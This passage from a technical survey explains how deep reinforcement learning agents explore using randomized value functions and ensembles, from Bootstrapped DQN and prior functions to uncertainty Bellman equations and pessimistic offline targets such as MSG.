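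An agent that moves at random earns the reward with probability $2^{-N}$, so it needs about a million episodes on average when $N = 20$ and about $10^{18}$ when $N = 60$. $\epsilon$-greedy exploration does even worse if each move to the right carries a small penalty, because the agent soon learns to prefer left and then moves right only by random choice, with probability $\epsilon/2$ per step. For $N = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the chance of reaching the reward is about $10^{-13}$ per episode, compared with 1 in 1,024 for purely random moves.

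Now suppose the agent knows how its moves work, but not whether the final step gives a reward of 1 or −1, and considers the two equally likely. If it draws one of these rewards at the start of each episode and acts on it throughout, it has a one-half chance of walking to the far end each time, so it learns the true reward after two episodes on average, however long the chain is. If an agent with the same posterior instead makes a new draw at every step, it goes right with probability one half each time and again needs about $2^N$ episodes.

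*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* calls random deviations from the best-looking action "dithering". It calls exploration "myopic" when the agent seeks information but looks only one step ahead. A myopic agent makes no progress on the chain because none of the early moves reveals anything. Deep exploration considers what an action will let the agent learn later, so the agent may accept losses for several steps to reach an informative state.

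### Randomized least-squares value iteration

*Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) introduced an algorithm that draws whole value functions, randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and the Q-function at step $h$ is linear in known features, $\theta_h^\top\phi(s,a)$. Before each episode the algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it takes all the transitions $(s_i, a_i, r_i, s_i')$ recorded at that step and solves

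$$\tilde\theta_h = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \Big(r_i + \max_{a'}\tilde Q_{h+1}(s_i',a') + w_i - \theta^\top\phi(s_i,a_i)\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta-\theta_h^0\rVert^2 .$$

Here $w_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, $\theta_h^0$ is a draw from the prior, and $\tilde Q_{h+1}$ is the random function just fitted for the following step. The algorithm therefore applies perturb-and-fit once per time step. The agent then takes the best action under the resulting functions at each step of the episode, adds the new transitions to its data, and starts again with new noise.

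Suppose the agent has walked through the first nine states of a chain a hundred times but has never gone right from the tenth. The noise nearly averages out at the visited states, but the value of the untried action is still a draw from the prior, which might be 0.8 in one episode and $-0.3$ in another. When the draw is 0.8, it enters the targets for the ninth state, then the eighth, and so on back to the start, so the agent walks through the nine familiar states to try the new action.

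For tabular problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $L$ episodes of length $H$, *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* proves that the expected regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAHL}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. On a chain where $S$ and $H$ both equal $N$, the number of episodes needed to make that average small grows as a power of $N$, far more slowly than $2^N$. No algorithm can guarantee a worst-case regret below the order of $H\sqrt{SAL}$, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The two bounds are only loosely comparable, because the upper bound is an average over a prior on environments. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) later proved a polynomial bound that holds for every tabular environment.

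RLSVI refits its value functions from scratch before every episode. With a neural network, that would mean training a new network each time. An ensemble avoids this by keeping a fixed set of random value functions and updating all of them as data arrive.

### Bootstrapped DQN

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) builds such an ensemble into a single network. Its $K$ output branches, or heads, share a stack of convolutional layers, and each head is a separate Q-function.

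At the start of an episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes that head's best action until the episode ends. It stores each transition in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience, together with a data mask of $K$ random numbers. The mask determines which heads train on that transition. If each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every head trains on a random half of the data. Poisson numbers with mean 1 imitate Efron's bootstrap, and exponential ones imitate Rubin's Bayesian bootstrap.

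In training, the algorithm samples a batch of transitions from the buffer. For each head that the mask allows, it computes a TD target from a slightly older copy of the same head and moves the head's estimate towards that target. Each head has its own target so that its value estimate for a distant state can propagate back to the start. All $K$ heads send gradients into the shared layers, so the algorithm divides those gradients by $K$. At test time, the agent takes the action that most heads rate highest.

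The first tests used chains on which the best policy is again to go right at every step. An agent counted as having learned a chain once it had completed 100 episodes with the best possible return. Without deep exploration, this takes at least $99 + 2^{N-11}$ episodes on average. That is 611 for $N = 20$ but 2,147 for $N = 22$, more than the 2,000 episodes each agent had. Only Bootstrapped DQN learned long chains.

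Bootstrapped DQN beat two agents that had the same heads and the same training but chose actions differently. One picked a new head at every step, and the other always followed the majority vote. Neither explored deeply, so having several heads was not enough unless the agent followed one of them for a whole episode.

The Atari experiments used ten heads and 200 million frames in each of 49 games. Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster than DQN on average and took less than 20 per cent more computing time, but its peak scores were hardly better. In the published tables it beats Double DQN, a variant of DQN that overestimates values less, in 24 games, loses in 24 and ties in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, DQN received no reward in 200 million frames. Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million but failed to learn from that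 success.

Osband, Blundell and colleagues point out that many Atari games reward each small step towards the best policy, which suits dithering. The games are therefore a weak test of deep exploration. The agent also took random actions early in training, with $\epsilon$ falling from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps.

### Diversity without data masks

The Atari agent used no data masks, so all ten heads trained on every transition. If each head trains on only a fraction $p$ of the data, training needs about $1/p$ times as many updates, and every value of $p$ worked about equally well in trials. Chen and colleagues also trained all their Q-functions on the same data, as did Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*.

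Without masks, the heads differ at first only in their random starting weights. Osband, Blundell and colleagues suggest that training then amplifies these differences. Two heads with slightly different estimates for the next state compute different targets from the same transition, and repeated refitting to those targets can push them further apart. The researchers add that Atari games are deterministic, so the recorded outcomes contain no noise for resampling to capture. But they found that resampling was essential on a small regression problem with noisy data and no TD targets.

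They call for more research on when heads can safely share all their data. Nothing ensures that the spread among the heads' estimates matches the true uncertainty, and the same was true of the linear models that kept part of their starting weights.

### When every observed reward is zero

Training can also erase the differences between heads. If the agent has never received a reward, every TD target is $\gamma$ times the head's own estimate for the next state. For a head that starts with an estimate of 0.5 everywhere, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the targets are 0.495 in the first round and 0.490 in the second. After 500 rounds the estimate is below 0.004, and a head that started at $-0.5$ is just as close to zero. Because the network generalises, it may also predict values near zero for unvisited states. Data masks do not help, because every resample contains only zero rewards. If moving carries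 any penalty, the greedy action under every head is to stand still.

In their 2018 work on prior functions, Osband and colleagues illustrated the problem using eleven points on a line, ten with value 0 and the rightmost with value 5. A plain ensemble fitted the points and had almost no spread anywhere. A bootstrapped ensemble had a wide spread to the right of the last point, because some resamples leave that point out, but almost none to the left of the data.

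Their remedy gives each member of Bootstrapped DQN a prior function $p_k$, multiplied by a scale $\beta$ that the designer chooses:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a).$$

Both the prediction and the TD target use the sum of the trained part $f_k$ and the prior function. Training makes $f_k$ cancel the prior function at states the agent has visited, so the members come to agree there but still differ at unvisited states.

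A rough calculation shows why this produces exploration. Suppose $f_k$ is zero at a new state with two actions, and the prior function gives each action an independent Gaussian value centred on zero. Each member then has a 3 in 4 chance of assigning a positive value to at least one action. Among twenty members, the chance that none does is about $10^{-12}$. When the agent picks a member that assigns the new state a high enough value, it heads for that state, even if the state is many steps away and the moves towards it have negative rewards. No member has to start with the correct policy for the whole task, which would be exponentially unlikely.

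Osband and colleagues tested this on an $N \times N$ grid that later benchmarks call Deep Sea. The agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. It receives a reward of 1 only in the bottom right corner, and each earlier move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. The best policy therefore has a return of 0.99, and every other policy has a return of zero or less. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly between states.

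The experiments compared several agents on grids up to $N = 60$, using twenty ensemble members and up to 500,000 episodes. Only the agent that used prior functions succeeded on large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Bootstrapping alone did much better than $\epsilon$-greedy exploration but failed on large grids, and anchoring the weights to their random starting values added little. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited states also did much worse than the agent with prior functions, even when given exact visit counts.

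The second task was to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart. The agent earned a reward only while the pole was upright and the cart was centred, and it was penalised for moving the cart. The agent with prior functions learned to do this, while $\epsilon$-greedy DQN, an ensemble without priors and a leading continuous-control algorithm never earned a positive return. When the prior's scale $\beta$ was small, the agent ended up standing still, and when it was large, the agent took longer to unlearn its random values. The prior also made a large difference to exploration in Montezuma's Revenge.

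### How many members are enough

Thompson sampling draws a new sample from the posterior each time, while an ensemble reuses the same few members. If by chance no member assigns a high value to the best action, the agent may never try it and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Theorists have worked out how many members are enough to prevent this in the linear bandit. This problem has no later states, and the expected reward of an action is linear in $d$ known features.

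*Ensemble Sampling* (2017) bounded the regret over $T$ decisions by that of Thompson sampling plus an error proportional to $\varepsilon T$. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) puts the number of members needed for this at about $K/\varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is now the number of actions. If $\varepsilon$ stays fixed, the error grows linearly and eventually dominates the bound. Keeping the error at the order of $\sqrt{dT}$ means shrinking $\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt{d/T}$, which requires about $KT/d$ members. With $K = 10$ actions, $d = 10$ features and $T = 1{,}000$ decisions, that is about 1,000 members, as many as the samples Thompson sampling would need to draw a fresh one for each decision.

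Later proofs need far fewer ensemble members. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) showed that small ensembles suffice, but its regret bound was larger than Thompson sampling's by a factor of the ensemble size. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) removed that factor. For $d$ features and $T$ decisions, an ensemble of about $d\log T$ members has regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, which matches Thompson sampling up to logarithmic factors. With 20 features and 10,000 decisions, $d\log T$ is about 184, and the required ensemble size is that number times an unspecified constant.

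*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (2026) proves that, with high probability, at least a tenth of the ensemble members are optimistic enough about the best action throughout the run. An agent that picks a member at random therefore gets an optimistic one at least a tenth of the time, so it keeps testing the best action. For $K$ actions, this gives a regret of order $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, which is below $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ when $\log K$ is smaller than $d$.

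None of these proofs covers deep networks. If $d$ were the number of weights in a value network, an ensemble of size $d\log T$ would have millions of members. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) lists 20 as the largest ensemble reported for Bootstrapped DQN and 10 for several other methods. Larger ensembles helped on Deep Sea, but the benefit levelled off fairly early. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* acknowledges that ensembles have no clear advantage in linear problems, where exact Thompson sampling is easy, and presents its theory as a test of whether the method is sound.

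### Optimism and voting

An agent can also explore without picking a member at random. Chen and colleagues take the action with the largest

$$\mu(s,a) + \lambda\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the Q-functions. Suppose one action has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and another has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 1.5. With their setting of $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are 1.01 and 1.05, so the agent tries the less certain action. This follows the upper-confidence methods for bandits, which judge each action by an optimistic estimate of its value.

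One study compared four agents on 49 Atari games, training each for 40 million frames with two runs per game. The upper-confidence agent had the best score in 30 games. It also had the highest score in 28 games when compared with published results for an agent with a count-based bonus, which had trained on five times as many frames. The evidence is weaker for the games that most need exploration. In the five games with sparse rewards, the upper-confidence agent had the best score in two, as did an agent that followed the ensemble's majority vote.

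The voting agent has no exploration strategy, yet it beat both Double DQN and Bootstrapped DQN in most games. So an ensemble can raise Atari scores simply because ten Q-functions together choose better actions than one.

### The curse of diversity

Lin and colleagues separated the two effects. They trained Bootstrapped DQN on 55 Atari games, using ten fully separate networks that shared all their data. They then evaluated it both by letting the networks vote and by picking a single network for each episode, as during training. They compared the results with those of Double DQN, given the same amount of experience.

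In most games the individual members did worse than Double DQN, but voting raised the scores considerably and often made up the whole loss. In most of the games where the voting ensemble beat Double DQN, its individual members were clearly worse, so the advantage in those games came mainly from voting. Individual members of a similar ensemble also did worse than a single agent in three of four MuJoCo tasks.

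Lin and colleagues attributed the loss to members learning mostly from data that other members generated. In an ensemble of ten, each member generates only about a tenth of the shared experience. If a member overestimates an action that the others rarely take, the data contain few trials that would correct it. A single agent keeps trying the actions it overestimates, so its own data correct the error.

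To test this explanation, they trained two agents together on the same batches from a shared buffer. An active agent controlled 90 per cent of the episodes and a passive agent the other 10 per cent. The pair is like a ten-member ensemble in which nine members are identical. Since both agents learned from the same data, any gap between them had to come from how much of that data each had generated and how poorly it learned from the rest.

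The passive agent did much worse. The gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and the individual members of Bootstrapped DQN, and both gaps tended to be larger in the same games. This is strong evidence that training on data from other policies is enough to cause the worse performance.

Lin and colleagues stress that the experiment does not show that varied exploration is useless. Both tandem agents saw the same states, so it cannot measure the value of seeing more states. Individual members of Bootstrapped DQN did better than the passive agent, even though their data came from a more varied set of policies. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that wider coverage probably helps a great deal, but that the difficulty of learning from others' data hides the benefit.

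The simple remedies had drawbacks. A larger replay buffer helped in some MuJoCo tasks but made little difference in the four Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less. A better remedy was to give each network extra outputs that predict the other members' values. This increased the number of parameters by at most 5 per cent on Atari. In the MuJoCo task Humanoid, it cut the gap to a single agent from roughly 3,000 points to about 500. With voting or averaging, these ensembles had the best overall results in both Atari and MuJoCo.

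The curse of diversity weakens the Atari evidence for ensemble exploration but not the evidence from chain environments. On a chain, an agent with the same heads fails if it chooses actions by vote, because the heads that give exploratory actions the highest value are usually outvoted.

### Sequential Monte Carlo ensembles

Prior functions keep the members apart, but outside linear models they do not make them posterior draws. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2024), in *Bayesian Ensembles for Exploration in Deep Q-Learning*, tried to get closer to the posterior with sequential Monte Carlo, a general method for tracking a changing distribution with a set of weighted samples. It moves from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions,

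$$p_t(\theta) \propto p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)^{\lambda_t},$$

in which $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1. At each stage the method gives more weight to networks that explain the data better. It may then replace poor networks with copies of good ones, and finally it moves each network with noisy gradient steps that approximately preserve the current distribution. In principle the weights correct a fault of ordinary ensembles with several solutions, where the starting weights decide how many members end up at each one.

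The Delft agent repeats this procedure whenever a new batch of experience arrives and whenever it updates its target networks. As in Bootstrapped DQN, it follows one network for a whole episode. It picks that network uniformly at random, ignoring the weights, because this gives more exploration. It also skips some of the copying to preserve diversity. So even this agent does not strictly sample from its own approximate posterior.

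With ten members, it did about as well as prior functions on a $30 \times 30$ Deep Sea. It did much better on the pole swing-up task, where prior functions failed to produce a useful policy with an ensemble of that size. Without the weighting and copying, the agent never received a reward on Deep Sea, so noisy gradient steps alone did not keep the networks diverse enough. The method's main drawback is that each update takes much longer than an ordinary one.

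In the dissertation *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Vaart (2026) concludes that sequential Monte Carlo does not explore more efficiently than standard ensembles in every environment. Van der Vaart adds that Bayesian methods are rarely used in practice because they often fail to beat simple ensembles and are harder to implement and tune.

Wrong assumptions may be part of the reason. Most of these methods assume that TD errors follow a Gaussian distribution, and van der Vaart's statistical tests rejected the standard assumptions on every benchmark. A more accurate calculation then only gets closer to the posterior of a wrong model. Priors based on data from unrelated tasks did improve performance in new environments.

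### Value ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Several recent agents keep the ensemble but return to $\epsilon$-greedy exploration. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use ten heads with data masks at $p = 0.5$, because they want the heads to learn independently. Their agent uses disagreement to choose which past transitions to train on. A transition gets the priority

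$$\tfrac12\log\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic uncertainty}}{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}}\right),$$

where the epistemic part includes both the disagreement and the squared distance between the average prediction and the target. The second term matters because members that all make the same error do not disagree. On 57 Atari games, this agent had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that ranked transitions by TD error.

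*Ensemble Elastic DQN* (2025) uses an ensemble to reduce overestimation. Its targets use the members' average after one step and their minimum after several steps. All members train on the same target, so one explanation for the diversity in Bootstrapped DQN does not apply. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) averages 16 value networks to choose actions and lowers $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.05 over the first 5 million of 25 million steps. An agent that always acts on the average cannot consistently follow one member's value estimates, so these ensembles do not explore deeply.

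Other researchers use random value functions without an ensemble. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) trains a single network on a randomly weighted mixture of real transitions and artificial ones from a prior, much like the Bayesian bootstrap with imaginary observations added. The agent keeps each draw fixed for a whole episode. The method aims to explore as deeply as an ensemble with about as much compute as an ordinary DQN. Computing a posterior only for the network's last layer takes less compute, but it failed on a $20 \times 20$ Deep Sea, with a regret of 9,959, the same as plain DQN's. The paper's explanation is that the features below the last layer collapse at unvisited states, so the posterior cannot distinguish those states.

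## Passing uncertainty through temporal-difference targets

An agent that is uncertain about the value of a late state should also be uncertain about the value of every earlier state that leads to it. Deep exploration depends on this, and so does caution, because a policy that leads to unfamiliar states is risky from its first step. A value function learns about distant states only through its TD targets, so the way an ensemble computes those targets determines whether the uncertainty reaches the early states.

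Suppose three ensemble members estimate a state's value as 2, 0 and −2, an earlier state always leads to it without a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. If each member computes its target from its own estimate, the targets are 1.8, 0 and −1.8. The standard deviation shrinks from 1.63 to 1.47, which is correct because the earlier state is worth 0.9 times as much as the later one. If all three members train on the average of their estimates, every target is 0. Their estimates for the earlier state then become the same, although the ensemble has learned nothing about the later one. Bootstrapped DQN avoids this by giving each head its own target.

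### Why squared error loses the variance

Methods that store a mean and a variance for each value, with no ensemble, can lose the uncertainty in the same way. Osband and colleagues prove this in a short lemma. Let the target be a random variable $Y \sim N(\mu_Y, \sigma_Y^2)$, and describe the earlier state's value by $X \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the expected squared error is

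$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2 .$$

The minimum is at $\mu = \mu_Y$ and $\sigma = 0$. The fitted distribution therefore has the right mean but no uncertainty, even though it could have matched the correct answer, a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_Y^2$. Osband and colleagues note that most work at the time on variational inference in reinforcement learning, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, used exactly this loss.

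The mistake is to treat the two sides as independent. If the later state is worth 2, the earlier one must be worth 1.8, not −1.8. An ensemble with separate targets preserves this relationship because the same member estimates both values. If each member instead took its target from a randomly chosen member at every update, least squares would pull all three estimates towards 0, just as the shared average does.

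Separate targets only pass on whatever spread the members have. If small starting weights make the spread at the late state ten times too small, the spread at the earlier states will also be ten times too small.

### Passing back a variance

An agent can also pass back a single number, the variance. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived an equation for doing this. Draw one environment from the posterior, with mean rewards $\hat\mu$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$. Under a fixed policy $\pi$, its Q-values satisfy

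$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

A different draw gives different Q-values, and the aim is to find their variance over all draws.

The derivation assumes that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. Adding the time step to the state guarantees this for episodes of fixed length. The derivation also assumes that rewards are bounded, so that no Q-value exceeds some $Q_{\max}$ in absolute value, and that the agent's uncertainty about one state is independent of its uncertainty about another. Under these assumptions, the later values $\hat Q(s',a')$ are independent of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat P$ at the current state.

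The variance of $\hat Q(s,a)$ therefore splits into the variance of the reward and the variance of the sum. Two inequalities deal with the sum. First, the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares, which lets one treat each successor separately. For a single successor, independence gives

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat P\hat Q') = \operatorname{var}(\hat P)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat Q'^2] + (\mathbb{E}\hat P)^2\operatorname{var}(\hat Q').$$

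Second, $\mathbb{E}[\hat Q'^2]$ is at most $Q_{\max}^2$. Putting these together,

$$\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s,a) \le \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\mathbb{E}[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)]\operatorname{var}\hat Q(s',a'),$$

$$\nu(s,a) = \operatorname{var}\hat\mu(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\operatorname{var}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mathbb{E}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)} .$$

Replacing the inequality with an equals sign gives the uncertainty Bellman equation. Its solution $u$ is never below the true posterior variance, but both inequalities can make it much larger. The local uncertainty $\nu$ depends only on what the agent knows about this one state and action. In the tabular case, $\nu$ shrinks roughly as one over the number of visits.

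A discount factor $\gamma$ multiplies the variance passed back by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three members' variance of 2.67 becomes $0.81 \times 2.67 = 2.16$, a standard deviation of 1.47.

Many earlier exploration methods added up standard deviations along a path instead of variances. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with two actions. One gives a single reward with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the other leads through $H$ states whose rewards each have noise variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ trials of each, the value of either action has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Adding variances along the chain gives this result, while adding standard deviations gives a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$, which is $\sqrt H$ times too large. With $H = 10$, the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the single reward before the two exploration bonuses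 were equal. In a simulation where the single reward was the better choice, an agent that added standard deviations took much longer to learn this.

For Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a DQN a second output that learns $u$ through TD updates, much as the first learns $Q$. They computed the local uncertainty from the network's last-layer features. At every step, the agent adds Gaussian noise to each action's value, with a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt u$, then takes the action with the highest total. The method beat DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration in 51 of 57 games, and the better of two versions raised the median score from 79 to 126 per cent of a human expert's. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that Atari violates several of the theorem's assumptions, and call the method a heuristic.

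A variance measures how uncertain a value is, but not which values rise and fall together. An agent that draws new noise at every step therefore doesn't explore deeply, even when the full variance reaches the first state of a chain. An agent that always adds a positive multiple of $\sqrt u$ doesn't have this problem.

### An exact version

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that makes the equation exact. Their assumptions are the same, except that they take the rewards as known to simplify the statement. Write $p$ for the probabilities of the next state under the policy, $\bar p$ for their posterior mean, $V^p$ for the value function in environment $p$, and $\bar V$ for its posterior mean. The posterior variance $U$ of the value then satisfies

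$$U(s) = \gamma^2 u(s) + \gamma^2\sum_{s'}\bar p(s'\mid s)\,U(s'),$$

$$u(s) = \operatorname{var}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\operatorname{var}_{s'\sim p}\big[V^p(s')\big]\Big].$$

The first term of $u$ measures how much the average value varies across possible next states. This variation comes from both chance and ignorance, and the second term subtracts the part due to chance.

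Their numerical example has two sticky doors. The robot gets one push at each, and the room behind the second door is worth 100, with no discounting. The first door opens with probability 0.7 or 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5 or 0.4, and all four combinations are equally likely. The value at the second door is therefore 50 or 40, with a variance of 25. The value at the first door is 35, 28, 30 or 24, with a variance of 15.7.

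The table compares three versions of the equation. The middle row uses a tighter bound that Zhou and colleagues published in 2020. The original bound takes $Q_{\max}$ as 100, the highest value any state can have.

| Version | Local term, first door | Variance, second door | Variance, first door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 109.9 | 101.0 | 175.5 |
| Tighter bound | 5.1 | 25 | 21.3 |
| Exact equation | −0.6 | 25 | 15.7 |

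The original bound is eleven times too large, mainly because it multiplies the uncertainty about each door by $Q_{\max}^2$, however little the outcomes differ in value. The tighter bound is still 36 per cent too large. Let $\delta$ be the probability of getting through the first door. The value at that door is $\delta$ times the value at the second, so the second door's variance should be weighted by $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = 0.425$. A Bellman equation weights it by the average probability of reaching the second door, 0.65, which adds $0.225 \times 25 = 5.6$ too much. The exact local term subtracts this excess, so it can be negative. If the environment and the policy are deterministic, there is no excess and the tighter bound is exact.

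In experiments on Deep Sea, agents that added a multiple of the standard deviation to the value all found the reward sooner than an agent that sampled a whole environment from the posterior for each episode. The agent using the exact equation did best. It also had the lowest regret in a grid of seven rooms, where the agent can return to earlier states and the theorem doesn't apply. There it did much better than an agent that took the variance over Q-functions computed in sampled environments. This is a little odd, because taking that variance requires none of the theorem's assumptions. The sampled Q-functions gave larger variances, so the agent using the exact equation may have done better because it explored less, rather than because it measured the uncertainty better.

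The exact version did not transfer well to neural networks. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), by the same researchers, reports that the local term of the tighter bound was typically about 0.001, even when the ensemble's value functions differed widely. That term measures how the *average* value function varies between the predicted next states, and the average can be nearly flat. The researchers replaced the term with the variance among the value functions themselves, which is easier to compute but gives an upper bound again. The new term also counts the same uncertainty repeatedly, because the spread at one state already includes uncertainty about later ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant variance $v$ along a very long path, the equation would return about $49v$.

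*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) combines the original equation with planning. Its agents resemble AlphaZero, which searches through a tree of possible moves and uses a value network to judge the positions where the search stops. Even an agent that knows the rules perfectly can be wrong about those values, because it trained the network on limited experience. The search adds up discounted variances along each planned path, then adds a learned estimate of $u$ at the end. On Deep Sea, this agent was much faster than an otherwise identical one that did not use the search to estimate uncertainty. The network that predicts $u$ can also be wrong at unfamiliar states, so the method adds a measure of novelty there.

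### Shared pessimistic targets

In offline learning, many methods share targets on purpose. They are usually actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, is the policy and one or more Q-functions, the critics, judge its actions. All critics train on the same pessimistic target, often

$$y = r + \gamma\,\big(\text{mean} - \text{standard deviation}\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = r + \gamma\,\min_i Q_i ,$$

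where the statistics are taken over the critics' values for the next state and the actor's action there.

For the three members, the first formula gives a target of −1.47 and the second −1.8. The spread at the earlier state is again zero, but the uncertainty has lowered the value, so it still makes the agent cautious. With separate targets, subtracting the standard deviation at the end gives $0 - 1.47 = -1.47$. This matches the first formula here, but the two approaches generally give different results.

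Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared them for very wide networks. Let $X$ be the state-action pairs in the dataset, $R$ their rewards, and $X'$ the next states paired with the policy's actions. With $\Theta$ for the neural tangent kernel, define

$$C = \Theta(X',X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}, \qquad d = Q_0(X') - C\,Q_0(X).$$

Each entry of $C$ measures how much one training target affects the prediction at one next state. The vector $d$ is the part of a member's random starting function $Q_0$ that training leaves in place. One round of training on separate targets turns the current predictions $Q_t(X')$ into

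$$Q_{t+1}(X') = CR + d + \gamma C\,Q_t(X').$$

If $\gamma\lVert C\rVert < 1$, repeated rounds converge to $B(CR + d)$, where $B = I + \gamma C + \gamma^2C^2 + \dots$ adds up the effects of all later steps. Since $d$ averages zero, subtracting one standard deviation gives the lower bound

$$BCR - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(Bd)^2\big]},$$

with the square and the root applied to each entry.

With shared targets, every member receives the same number, so after each round the members differ only by $d$. The target subtracts that standard deviation in every round, and the result is

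$$BCR - B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]} .$$

With separate targets, each member's error is carried back through the earlier states before the standard deviation is taken. A standard deviation is never negative, so the penalty always lowers the value. With shared targets, the standard deviation is taken first and then carried back. This can turn the penalty into a bonus, because $B$ can have negative entries, since raising a network's prediction at one input may lower it at another.

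For example, suppose the dataset has one transition into state A and one into state B, with no rewards and a discount factor of 0.9. The leftover random parts at A and B are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. Suppose also that raising the first transition's target by 1 lowers the prediction at B by 5/9, and that the targets have no other effect at A or B. With shared targets, the pessimistic value of A is −1, so the first transition's target is −0.9. This raises the prediction at B to 0.5, and subtracting the standard deviation of 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.3, higher than the value of 0 without any pessimism. With separate targets, each member's value at B is its own leftover part minus half its value at A. The standard deviation at B is then $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.25} = 0.54$, so the lower bound is −0.54.

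To test whether this happens without such careful arrangement, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and random data. Each dataset had five episodes of five steps. They discarded the runs in which repeated training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining runs, or at least 22 per cent of them, shared targets gave a bonus to at least one next state. One such state out of 25 was enough for a run to count, and the rewards were pure noise, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in real datasets.

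They also tested small neural networks on a line from −1 to 1, with a policy that always moves right towards a reward, and removed all data from the middle third. With separate targets, the members agreed to the right of the gap and disagreed inside it and to its left, where the policy still has to cross it. Shared targets also gave a reasonable lower bound in this test. But as the networks approached the theorem's infinite-width limit, the spread with separate targets nearly vanished. The spread remained in equally wide networks set up to keep learning features. The theorem therefore describes networks whose spread is much less useful than that of networks people train, so the case for separate targets depends more on experiments.

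### MSG and the maze tasks

Ghasemipour and colleagues built an algorithm called MSG around separate targets. Each of its $N$ Q-functions has its own target network, a slowly updated copy that it uses to compute its targets. Pessimism enters only when the policy is updated, by choosing actions that maximise

$$\text{mean} + \beta\cdot\text{standard deviation}, \qquad \beta = -4 \text{ or } -8 .$$

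An optional term, with weight $\alpha$, raises the values of actions in the dataset relative to those of the policy's own actions, which helps when the data cover few kinds of behaviour. Subtracting four or eight standard deviations would be extreme if the spread were that of a well-scaled posterior, so $\beta$ is better read as a tuned coefficient.

The hardest tests were the D4RL "antmaze" tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze from one corner to the opposite one. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. It receives a reward only near the goal. The table shows scores out of about 100, next to those of implicit Q-learning, the best earlier method in these mazes.

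| Maze and dataset | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 members | MSG, 64 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

These results are from 2022, and MSG had the advantage of settings chosen separately for each maze. Comparing MSG with two versions that used shared targets is more informative, because they differed from it by only two lines of code. One used the mean minus the standard deviation, and the other used the minimum. Both failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether they had 4 members or 64, though each setting had only two runs.

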